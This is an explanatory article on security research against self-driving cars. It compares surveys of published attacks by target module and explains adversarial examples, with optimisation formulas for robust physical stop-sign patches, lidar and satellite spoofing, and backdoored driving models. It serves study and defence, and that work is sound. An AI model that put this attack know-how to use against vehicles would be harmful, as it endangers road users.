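# Which parts of self-driving systems researchers attack most, and why perception dominates

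## The parts of a self-driving system and the kinds of attack on them

A self-driving system is the set of sensors and software that drives a car, with or without a person supervising. Engineers call it the driving stack. The sensors measure the road and the car's own motion. The software turns those measurements into a description of the scene, works out where the car is, forecasts what other road users will do, chooses a path, and operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Over the past decade, security researchers have published many ways to make these systems fail. Most of their papers are about attacks on perception, the software that turns sensor data into objects, lanes, signs and traffic lights. It is hard to judge why without knowing what the other parts do, what sort of program runs in each, and how an attacker could reach them.

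The parts of a self-driving system are easiest to follow through one event. On 23 January 2026, outside a school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of a driverless taxi travelling at 17 mph. The taxi, which belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, braked, hit the child and stopped. She reported minor injuries. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the child as she began to emerge and slowed the taxi to under 6 mph before contact. The collision involved no attack, but the scene is an ordinary one that leaves little time to react, since a car at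 17 mph covers about 7.6 metres every second.

This section follows that scene through the textbook stack, in which each job has its own module. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this design. Waymo's current software is less neatly divided.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records reflected light as a flat image. It captures colour and texture, which a self-driving system uses to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. But a single image doesn't directly measure distance, and cameras work poorly in the dark.

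Lidar fires infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the surface that reflected the pulse. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates, and together the points form a "point cloud", a 3D picture of the surroundings. A partly hidden object, such as a child half emerged from behind an SUV, contributes few points.

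Radar does something similar with radio waves. A car's radar sends out chirps, signals whose frequency sweeps steadily, and mixes each echo with the outgoing chirp, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that organises a literature). The frequency gap between the echo and the outgoing chirp grows with the echo's delay, so it gives the distance. Motion towards or away from the car also shifts the frequency, which gives the speed. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but it produces a much coarser picture than a camera or lidar.

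Two other sensors measure the car's own position and motion. A receiver for GPS or a similar satellite system computes the car's absolute position from the timing of signals from several satellites. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rate of turn, which the software uses to keep estimating the car's position when the satellite signal drops out.

Companies disagree about how many types of sensor a car needs. Waymo (2026) says its newest hardware has cameras, lidar and radar with overlapping coverage, so that the lidar and radar fill in when rain or dirt limits a camera. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

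### From measurements to the brakes

Perception takes in the images, point clouds and radar returns. From a camera image it typically produces a list of detections, each with a box around an object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. From a point cloud it produces three-dimensional boxes. Other parts of perception report lane lines and the state of traffic lights. Deep networks do nearly all of this. They are models with many layers that learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a box and a label leave out scene context that later modules could have used, such as the queue of cars outside a school in Santa Monica.

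A detector usually treats each frame separately. Tracking, which many authors count as part of perception, joins the detections into one object with a history and a velocity. The common tool is a Kalman filter, a formula that dates from long before deep learning. It predicts where the object should be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the new detection, and settles on a value between the two:

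new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case K is a number between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the measurement is likely to be more reliable than the prediction. The filter also has rules for when to create and delete a track, the system's record of an object. The test stack in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) runs at 20 frames per second, needs four frames of detection to create a track, and deletes it only after 40 frames in a row without a detection. At 17 mph the car would travel about a metre and a half before the track existed, and the detector could then miss the object for nearly two seconds before the track was deleted. Shen and colleagues chose those settings for stop signs, and a commercial system may well react faster to a child. Still, most modular stacks apply some rule of this kind before a detector's mistake can affect braking.

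Localisation, which runs alongside, uses satellite, inertial, lidar or camera data together with a stored map to estimate the car's heading and its position, often to within centimetres. Driverless cars usually rely on a high-definition map, which records lanes and road features in fine detail. Autoware's *Localization*, the documentation of an open-source driving stack, describes a default setup with no deep network. One program aligns the live point cloud with the mapped one, another estimates motion from the IMU and the vehicle's speed, and a variant of the Kalman filter combines the results. For the taxi in Santa Monica, this module would supply its position in the lane, and hence how much room it had to swerve.

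The prediction module receives the tracks, usually with the map, and forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Autoware advertises prediction that learns from data, while Khan and colleagues cite an older statistical method that extends a time series. Both methods depend on a road user's past movement, so they have little data on a child who has been visible for only half a second.

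Planning turns the forecasts, the car's position and the route into a trajectory, which is a path with speeds along it. Many planners follow hand-written rules or use an optimiser to find the path with the lowest combined risk, discomfort and delay. The planner in Shen and colleagues' test stack keeps to the middle of the lane at a set speed and slows for obstacles and stop signs. For a stop sign, it calculates the braking distance from the current speed and a comfortable deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, that distance is about 8.5 metres by the standard formula, speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If a child appears closer than that, the car has to brake harder than the comfortable rate to stop in time.

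Planners are becoming learned models too. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a generative model produces each taxi's trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them.

Control is the last and most traditional step. It turns the trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, and continually corrects for the difference between where the car is and where it should be. Shen and colleagues used two textbook controllers that updated 100 times a second, compared with 20 times a second for the upstream modules.

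Researchers divide self-driving systems into parts differently. Khan and colleagues put localisation and prediction inside planning. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, treat sensor fusion as a separate layer from perception. The meaning of a statement such as "few attacks target planning" therefore depends on what the author counts as planning.

### Sensor fusion and end-to-end driving

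Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Early fusion merges the data before detection, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image and giving both to one network. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results. If the lidar's box, projected onto the image, overlaps the camera's box by more than a set fraction, the software treats them as the same object. Localisation also fuses data, as the Autoware example shows.

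End-to-end driving replaces the chain of modules with one trained model that maps sensor data to a path or directly to steering and speed. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use the term for any learned system whose training aims at the final driving action, and they stress that many such systems keep recognisable internal stages for objects, maps and forecasts. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that end-to-end designs served only for demonstrations, but this is no longer true. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved its consumer system to a single network in 2024. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows camera, lidar and radar data entering one fusion encoder, with a decoder that outputs both forecasts of other road users and driving actions. Research on attacks mostly assumes the older, modular design, so the separate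 targets it names correspond only loosely to the parts of some cars now on the road.

The effect of an attack also depends on whether a human is supervising the car. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and most of the attack literature concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches and must be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system. At Level 4, the car needs no driver but operates only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo's service is at this level and had reached 14 cities by September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. A human may catch an error in a Level 2 car, whereas a Level 4 car has to recover by itself. The two levels also rely on different modules; Shen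 and colleagues associate Level 2 with camera-based lane detection and Level 4 with localisation that fuses several sensors.

### Attacking a sensor and attacking the algorithm behind it

"An attack on lidar" can mean an attack on the sensor's measurements or on the network that interprets them. An attacker can fire laser pulses into the lidar so that it records points where nothing stands. Or an attacker can leave an oddly shaped object on the road. The lidar then measures the shape correctly, but the network processing the point cloud fails to report an obstacle.

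Surveys sort papers either by the module whose output goes wrong, as Shen and colleagues do, or by the sensor involved, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) do in *SoK*. *SoK* also separates direct interference with the hardware from adversarial manipulation of the data. The same attack can therefore fall into different categories. For example, a car moves while its lidar completes a scan, so the software uses position data to correct the point cloud. Fake satellite signals can corrupt that correction and distort the cloud until the detector misses objects. Shen and colleagues list this attack under lidar perception, while Zhang and colleagues list it under satellite spoofing. Lidar is also used for localisation, so a "lidar attack" may have nothing to do with detecting objects.

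### Routes, knowledge and measurement

Shen and colleagues also supply most of the terms for describing an attack. They distinguish three routes an attacker can take into the stack.

A physical-world attack changes the road scene, not the car. For example, a pattern printed on clothing can stop a camera detector from detecting the wearer. Researchers have also altered stop signs, road surfaces and the shapes of traffic cones, and one group used a drone to hold a board in the air so that a lidar detector missed the vehicle in front.

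A sensor attack feeds a sensor false signals, such as laser pulses that make a lidar register a pedestrian who is not there. Other examples are fake radar echoes, fake satellite signals, and sound that disturbs the motion sensors in a camera's stabiliser and blurs the image. The border with physical-world attacks is a little arbitrary. Projecting a pattern onto a stop sign counts as a physical-world attack because it changes the scene, while shining a light beam into the lens counts as a sensor attack. Shen and colleagues also class a translucent sticker on the lens as a sensor attack.

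A cyber-layer attack needs access to the car's software, network, training data or servers. For example, malware could delete a pedestrian from the messages between perception and planning. An attacker could also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. One team used a backdoor to make an end-to-end driving model respond to a pattern on a roadside billboard. Tsai and colleagues also include false commands injected into steering and braking. An attacker with this kind of access can reach any module, including those that no sticker or laser can affect directly.

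Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know about the target. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about it and can compute a sticker's pattern directly from the detector's internal parameters. The result is usually an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has only some of this knowledge. They might not have the parameters but still be able to read the detector's confidence scores and adjust the pattern until the scores fall. A black-box attacker sees none of the internals and might design the sticker against a different model in the hope that it also fools the target.

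Researchers measure an attack's success in two ways. Component-level evaluation measures only the error in the targeted module, such as the share of video frames in which the detector misses a stop sign. System-level evaluation also runs the rest of the stack, on a real car or in a simulator, and records what the vehicle does, such as whether it stops at the line. If the tracker tolerates up to two seconds of missed detections, an attack can make the detector miss the sign in a large share of frames without changing the vehicle's behavior.

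## How published attacks are divided among the parts

Four surveys count published attacks by target. Perception ranks first, with 62% to 86% of attacks, in all three surveys that could have ranked another part first. The rest of the ranking varies much more between surveys. Localisation's share ranges from 0% to 15%, and end-to-end driving's is either 6% or a third, depending on the survey. Most of this variation comes from the rules for choosing and sorting papers.

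### What the four surveys counted

Shen and colleagues searched the paper lists of leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics from 2017 to 2021, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. To focus on attacks that could plausibly work on a real driving system, they excluded papers that alter digital images without explaining how anyone could make the same change on a road, and papers on general image classifiers that no representative driving system uses. Of the remaining 53 papers, 48 present new attacks and 8 present defences (a few do both). More than 86% of the work targets perception, with 60.0% on cameras and 21.5% on lidar. Localisation and end-to-end driving account for at most 6.2% each, and none of the work targets prediction or planning.

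Those percentages are shares of at least 65 entries, not of the 53 papers, because 65 is the smallest total that produces both 60.0% and 21.5%. A total of 65 would consist of 39 camera entries, 14 lidar entries and 12 others, and it fits the remaining percentages too. An entry seems to be one paper's attack or defence on one target, so some papers count several times. A 2021 paper on invisible infrared light, for example, appears under object detection, traffic-light detection and camera localisation, and again among the defences. Perception's share of the attacks in this corpus is similar whether one counts entries or papers. Without the defences, perception has about 46 of 54 entries (85%), and 43 of the 48 attack papers (90%) target it at least in part.

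*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has much stricter inclusion criteria. It counts only papers that attack a deep network in an autonomous vehicle and report what the vehicle then did wrong, such as leaving its lane or hitting something. The database search covered January 2017 to January 2024 and returned 9,748 papers. Filtering by journal and conference left 1,125, screening titles left 83, and screening abstracts left 30. Following citations in both directions raised the number to 50, and a full reading left 21. Of these, 13 attack perception, 7 attack end-to-end models, 1 attacks prediction and planning, and none attacks localisation or control. Three of the 21 are about drones.

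Khan and colleagues started from 124 candidates and kept 48 papers from 2019 to 2025: 17 on cameras, 17 on lidar, 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion. They included only work on perception, so their counts show how attacks are divided among the sensors but can't measure perception's share of all attacks. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) covers only lidar, so it can't measure that share either. Surveys like these add to the impression that perception dominates, but they aren't evidence for it.

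The broadest survey, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on cars, ground robots and drones. It includes attacks that corrupt sensor measurements or exploit the resulting errors, but excludes end-to-end driving and attacks on the networks that connect vehicles. It gives no totals by module, but its table of attacks lists 71 distinct papers in 34 groups. If each paper is counted under the module its group targets, 50 concern perception, 11 localisation, 5 prediction and 1 planning. The other 4 cover attacks that disturb inertial sensors, whose readings feed more than one module.

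| | Shen and colleagues | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years searched | 2017–2021 | 2017–January 2024 | 2019–2025 | 2015–2025 |
| Unit counted | 65 entries, attacks and defences | 21 attack papers | 48 papers | 71 attack papers |
| Perception, total | 56 (86%) | 13 (62%) | 48 (100%, by rule) | 50 (70%) |
| Perception: camera | 39 | no total given | 17 | 28 |
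| Perception: lidar | 14 | no total given | 17 | 14 |
| Perception: radar | 1 | no total given | 7 | 5 |
| Perception: several sensors or fusion | 2 | no total given | 7 | 3 |
| Localisation | 4 (6%) | 0 | out of scope | 11 (15%) |
| Prediction and planning | 0 | 1 (5%) | out of scope | 6 (8%) |
| Control | 0 | 0 | out of scope | 0 |
| End-to-end driving | 4 (6%) | 7 (33%) | out of scope | out of scope |
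| Other | 1 (2%), the vehicle's information hub | 0 | none | 4 (6%), inertial sensors |

### The same attack in different categories

Some of the differences in the table come from researchers classifying the same attack differently. Dirty Road, a 2021 attack by Sato and others, misleads a car's automatic lane-centring with patches on the road that look like dirt. Shen and colleagues list it under lane detection, within camera perception, and Khan and colleagues also class it as a camera attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count it as an attack on end-to-end driving, because they describe its target as a model that predicts the steering angle. Yet they class a very similar attack, which also uses small marks on the road to mislead the car about its lane, as an attack on perception.

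Papers differ even more over how to classify FusionRipper. It uses fake satellite signals to pull the car's estimated position off course, so Shen and colleagues list it under localisation. Zhang and colleagues do the same, and *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) also describes it as a localisation attack. But the module it attacks combines several sensors, and Khan and colleagues include it among their seven papers on fusion-based perception, although they record its target sensor as GPS.

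One attack is similarly hard to assign to either perception or prediction. Lou and others placed objects around a parked car so that the lidar detector slightly misjudged the car's position. The prediction module then forecast that the parked car would move, so the self-driving system braked. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an attack on prediction because the dangerous error arises there, while Khan and colleagues list it as a lidar attack in their main table.

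An attack that enters through one module and does its damage in another could reasonably go in either category. Even people working from shared definitions disagree about such cases. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had at least two team members read each paper and record their judgements in a spreadsheet with 228 cells. About 20 cells produced a major disagreement over which category applied, and about 80 produced a minor one over wording. The team needed 12 weekly meetings to settle them all. With only 21 papers in the final set, moving one paper from one category to another changes each category's share by almost five percentage points.

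### One corpus counted three ways

The 71 attack papers in Zhang and colleagues' table show how much the definition of perception matters. Suppose that any attack involving a camera, lidar or radar counts as an attack on perception. There are 31 papers on cameras, 20 on lidar, 5 on radar and 3 on camera and lidar together:

31 + 20 + 5 + 3 = 59 of 71, or 83%

Now suppose that what counts is the module the attack is aimed at. Eight of those 59 papers corrupt camera or lidar data in order to mislead localisation, and two go through lidar to reach prediction, so all ten drop out. One paper comes in from the satellite group, because its fake signals are meant to make the lidar detector fail:

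59 − 8 − 2 + 1 = 50 of 71, or 70%

A broader definition gives a higher figure. Tsai and colleagues include GPS receivers and inertial measurement units among the sensors of the perception system. By that rule the four satellite papers and the four inertial papers join the original 59:

59 + 4 + 4 = 67 of 71, or 94%

Perception's share of a single set of papers is 70%, 83% or 94%, depending on a definition that many authors mention only in passing. Planning's share changes by a larger factor. Zhang and colleagues count one paper on planning, about 1% of the total. Under Khan and colleagues' wider definition, which includes localisation and prediction, planning would have 17 papers, or 24%.

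The 70% figure seems the most useful for most purposes, because it separates modules that do different jobs. It also makes the comparison between sensors fairer. Cameras lead lidar by 31 to 20 across all attacks, but by 28 to 14 among attacks on perception, because lidar is also often used to attack localisation.

### What the selection rules remove

The surveys disagree more because they selected different papers than because they classified papers differently. Nine papers appear both in Shen and colleagues' tables and among the 21 that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues kept, which makes it possible to roughly separate the two effects.

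Shen and colleagues label 4 of their 54 attack entries, or 7%, as end-to-end driving. Among the nine shared papers, they label 2 that way, or 22%, so the stricter admission test alone triples the share. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues label 3 of the nine as end-to-end driving, or 33%, and the extra paper is Dirty Road. Across the same three counts, perception's share falls from 85% to 78% and then to 67%. Nine papers are far too few for precise estimates, but the final shares are close to those in the full set of 21.

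The reason is that most studies do not test how an attack affects the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues found system-level evaluation for only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences they checked, and for only 7.4% of those on camera object detection, the most studied target. Counting only attacks that make the whole vehicle fail therefore excludes many camera-detection papers. Papers on end-to-end driving qualify more easily because the attacked model directly outputs a path or a steering command. Even a paper on adversarial billboards that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used to tune their database search did not meet their own criterion, because it reported the effect on recorded data and not on a vehicle driving itself.

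Their rule about deep networks matters just as much for localisation, and it mostly explains the zero in the table. FusionRipper was evaluated at system level in simulation, so it could have met the requirement for a vehicle failure, but its target is a Kalman filter, which isn't a deep network. Autoware's default localisation contains no deep network either, so a survey of attacks on deep learning will find few attacks on localisation however many researchers publish. Such a survey also excludes attacks that make a sensor malfunction without involving a learned model. Zhang and colleagues include both kinds of work and count 11 papers on localisation and 4 on inertial sensors.

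Search terms can similarly affect the balance between sensors. Khan and colleagues searched for "LiDAR spoofing", "camera spoofing" and "radar spoofing", along with broader phrases such as "adversarial attacks". Using a separate query for each sensor probably finds more papers on the less common ones. "Spoofing" is also the usual word for feeding a sensor false signals, but it is used much less often for putting a sticker on a road sign, as many camera attacks do. These search choices may partly explain the exact tie at 17 papers each.

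These counts leave out whole areas of research. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on vehicle networks. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues filtered out communications journals and conferences, where much of that work would appear. Shen and colleagues refer readers to separate surveys for in-vehicle networks and sensor hardware. Satellite spoofing also has its own, much older literature. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* dates recognition of the problem to a 2001 assessment by the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre. Only 4 of the 71 attack papers in Zhang and colleagues' table cover GNSS, the general term for GPS and similar systems. Because the surveys measure only research on how automated vehicles sense and interpret the road, perception's share of all car security research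 would be smaller.

Most attacks in Shen and colleagues' corpus work from outside the car, with 63.0% changing the physical scene and 27.8% feeding a sensor false signals, while 11.1% need access to software, networks or training data. Half of all the attacks alter the surface texture of an object, for instance with a printed poster or camouflage paint. Two-thirds of the attacks assume the attacker has white-box knowledge of the target. Cyber-layer attacks are more common in drone research, where they made up 53.8% of attacks in the comparable survey that Shen and colleagues cite.

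### Which findings hold under every rule

Perception leads in every survey whose scope allowed a different result. Its lead is narrowest in Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' set, which has 13 papers on perception and 7 on end-to-end driving. Three papers would have to change category for the two to be equal. Some papers could arguably move the other way, because all seven end-to-end attacks work at least partly through the camera image, using such things as patches beside the road, painted lines or pictures on billboards. If the attacked model had been split into modules, most of these papers would probably have counted as attacks on camera perception.

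Cameras are never behind lidar, though the size of their lead varies a great deal. The ratio is nearly 3 to 1 in Shen and colleagues' corpus, 2 to 1 among Zhang and colleagues' perception papers, and even in Khan and colleagues'. Radar is well behind both in every survey that reports it. Attacks aimed specifically at the planner are rare everywhere, and no survey has a category of attacks on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking. (Attacks on a drone's inertial sensors do upset its controller, but they do so by corrupting the measurements it receives.)

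The second most attacked part depends on which papers a survey counts. It is localisation in the corpus with the broadest definition of an attack, and end-to-end driving in the corpus that requires a vehicle failure. The two tie in Shen and colleagues' corpus. Perception's share has no single correct figure, and the surveys support only a rough range of three-fifths to nine-tenths. The 86% figure describes attacks and defences on learned driving software up to 2021, and needs that qualification when quoted.

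### What has changed since 2021

Shen and colleagues trace the field to a 2017 paper titled "No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles." Two papers in 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. Of the papers Shen and colleagues surveyed, 85% appeared after 2019, so the best-known figures on how attacks are distributed come mainly from about two years of publications.

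The clearest change since then is the appearance of papers on prediction and planning. Shen and colleagues found none on either in 2021, while Zhang and colleagues list five on prediction and one on planning. In three of the prediction papers, the attacker drives an ordinary vehicle along a chosen path so that the victim's software correctly sees the vehicle but wrongly forecasts where it will go. The planning paper is about objects placed where they make a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. The planning paper that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include describes a different kind of attack, which tampers with the training of a controller for congested traffic so that a particular combination of speeds and positions makes the car accelerate or brake at the wrong moment. Both categories are still small compared with the 50 papers on perception.

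Lidar and radar also seem to have gained on cameras, although comparing whole surveys exaggerates the shift because their rules differ. Removing the papers that two surveys share gives a better comparison. Judging by authors and targets, about 15 of the 48 papers in Khan and colleagues' survey were already in Shen and colleagues' tables. Of the remaining 33 or so, roughly 11 are on cameras, 12 on lidar, 6 on radar and 4 on fusion. Most of these should be newer, and cameras no longer lead among them.

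Some of the difference is still due to where each survey searched. Khan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both searched conferences on mobile and networked systems, where work on radio signals is likely to appear, while Shen and colleagues did not. A few of the radar papers may therefore be older ones that Shen and colleagues missed. The rise from 1 radar entry to 5 or 7 papers suggests growing interest, but the numbers are too small to show how fast it has grown. The evidence for growth in lidar research looks stronger, because Shen and colleagues searched the main security and vision conferences exhaustively and would have found most earlier lidar papers there.

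The surveys give almost no information about the trend in attacks on end-to-end driving systems. Zhang and colleagues, whose search ran to 2025, excluded these systems as unusual architectures, even though Tesla's consumer cars already used one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count them, but their search stopped in January 2024. Research on attacking the newest commercial designs could have grown quickly since then without changing any of the figures in the table.

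## The view that perception is attacked most because it is exposed and easily fooled

Several surveys give similar reasons why perception is attacked most. Perception takes its input from public roads, where an outsider can change what the sensors measure without touching the car. Later modules rely on its output, so its mistakes can spread. It also depends on deep networks, and small, deliberate changes to the input can fool them. Some researchers add that carmakers increasingly rely on cameras. These reasons are strongest in combination, because a module that was only easy to reach or only easy to fool wouldn't attract many attacks.

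### Access from the road

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) gave an early version of the argument about access in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They reasoned that an attacker with no control over a vehicle's systems could still alter the objects the vehicle relies on. Anyone can walk up to a stop sign, but the planner's input exists only as data inside the car's computer.

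Shen and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole driving stack. They consider the lack of attacks on prediction and planning understandable, because stickers, lasers and fake signals act directly on the upstream modules. To feed false data to the prediction module, an outside attacker would usually have to fool perception first. In *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues conclude by elimination that attackers will most likely manipulate the network's inputs, which come from the sensors. Attackers could also tamper with the training data or steal the model, but the researchers argue that careful development should prevent or limit both.

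Published attacks mostly fit this account. Khan and colleagues found that 41 of their 48 studies manipulate sensor data before the software processes it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify the attacks in 12 of their 21 papers as outside attacks, in which the attacker changes the surroundings or interferes with a sensor. They consider these the easiest kind to mount. Only three of the 21 papers involve attacks that require access to the training process.

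But an attacker who can reach a sign also has to know what to put on it. Most published attacks assume white-box knowledge, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues doubt that such attacks are realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. Eykholt and colleagues had already argued that an attacker could closely approximate the model by reverse-engineering a car. Cameras are the easier target here too, because attacks that need no inside knowledge are largely confined to them, according to Khan and colleagues, while lidar and radar attacks tend to assume full knowledge. The argument from access is therefore more convincing for cameras than for perception as a whole.

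### Errors that pass downstream

Shafiee and colleagues describe perception as the first step between the outside world and the driving system, so an error there passes to later components and can end in a fatal decision. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues give the same reason for perception being the most frequent target in their set. Khan and colleagues note that each module uses the previous module's output as if it were correct. If perception misses a stopped truck, a planner in a modular stack has no other way to detect that the lane is blocked. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, add that sensor fusion or trajectory optimisation can amplify an error, and that there is little or no human oversight between the stages.

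A perception error can also disappear along the chain, for instance when a tracker tolerates a few missed frames, so it doesn't always change how the car drives. A bigger problem for the argument is that perception isn't the only module at the start of the chain. Localisation also takes in sensor data directly, and Shen and colleagues group it with perception as an upstream component. A wrong position reaches the planner just as a missed truck does. Being early in the chain may help explain why prediction, planning and control attract few attacks, but it can't explain why perception attracts so many more than localisation.

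### The move towards cameras

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe an industry-wide shift to designs that rely mainly or entirely on cameras, with Tesla as their chief example. Khan and colleagues attribute the popularity of cameras to their price. If a car has no other type of sensor, an attacker who fools the cameras doesn't have to deal with conflicting lidar data.

The trend in publications fits this argument poorly. If the shift in car design were driving the research, cameras' share of the papers should have grown, but lidar and radar seem to have gained on cameras. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that cameras were an important target before the shift and would have been one without it. Shen and colleagues mentioned millions of Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system already in use in 2022.

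### How tiny changes add up

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of research on the weakness of deep networks. A change that people can't see may make a network give a wrong answer, and there is a mathematical explanation for how this can happen.

To a computer, an image x is a long list of pixel values. A classifier is a function f that turns the list into a label. The attacker wants to find a change δ that produces a chosen wrong label y\*, such as "speed limit 45". Eykholt and colleagues state the problem like this:

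minimise H(x + δ, x) subject to f(x + δ) = y\*

H measures how much the altered image differs from the original, so the attacker is looking for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. A common choice for H is a norm, written ‖δ‖ₚ. With p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel. The condition after "subject to" is awkward to handle directly, so Eykholt and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

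minimise λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

J is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the network's output gets closer to y\*. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change small. Developers minimise the same sort of loss when they train a network, but they adjust the network's parameters, while the attacker keeps those fixed and adjusts the image.

A toy classifier shows why a small δ can be enough. Suppose a program decides whether a black-and-white photo of 100 × 100 pixels shows a stop sign. Each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness from 0 to 255. The program multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the total for one photo of a stop sign is +12.

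The attacker now darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 2 levels and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 2 levels. Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.002, but there are 10,000 of them:

12 − 10,000 × 0.002 = 12 − 20 = −8

The program no longer detects a stop sign, although a person would hardly notice a difference of 2 levels in 255. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. It typically changes the total by 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2, a hundredth of what the deliberate change does. A classifier can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

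A deep network isn't linear, but for small changes it often behaves roughly as if it were. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓJ, measures how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and it takes the place of the weights in the toy example. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, give the simplest formula, which they credit to Goodfellow and others:

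altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, true label))

Every pixel's value changes by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the true label less likely. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the network's parameters. An attacker without them can use substitute networks or, as Shafiee and colleagues explain, estimate the gradient by sending the target many queries.

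### Making a pattern work outside the computer

Changes of 2 brightness levels are no use on a street. A printer can't reproduce them reliably and a camera may not register them. The attacker can't control the background either, and the sign looks different from every distance and angle. To deal with these problems, Eykholt and colleagues extended the formula:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

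M is a mask that limits the change to certain areas of the sign, such as a few sticker-shaped patches. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The images xᵢ show the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. Some are real photographs, and others are made on a computer by cropping the sign or changing its brightness and shape. Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign in each image, so if the sign is tilted, the pattern tilts with it.

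Averaging the loss matters because all the images have to share one pattern δ. A pattern that works perfectly from five metres and fails everywhere else has a high average loss, so the calculation favours patterns that work reasonably well from many positions. However, these patterns are easy to see, so Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti, on the theory that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them.

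### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017 it was far from clear that these attacks would affect a moving car. Researchers had fooled a classifier with phone photographs of printed, altered images, but only from close up. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of distance. They photographed stop signs from a car, calculated altered versions and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

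At 0.5 metres, a standard detector called YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by the most effective of their three methods, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that an approaching car would recognise the sign in most frames and make the right decision most of the time.

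Lu and colleagues' own data gave some reasons for caution. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the attack had little room to reduce detection further. In a second experiment, with a traffic-sign classifier, one attack was more effective at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, which they attributed to its coarser pattern. They had also calculated each pattern from a single image, without averaging over viewpoints. They left the question open, writing that if nobody could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

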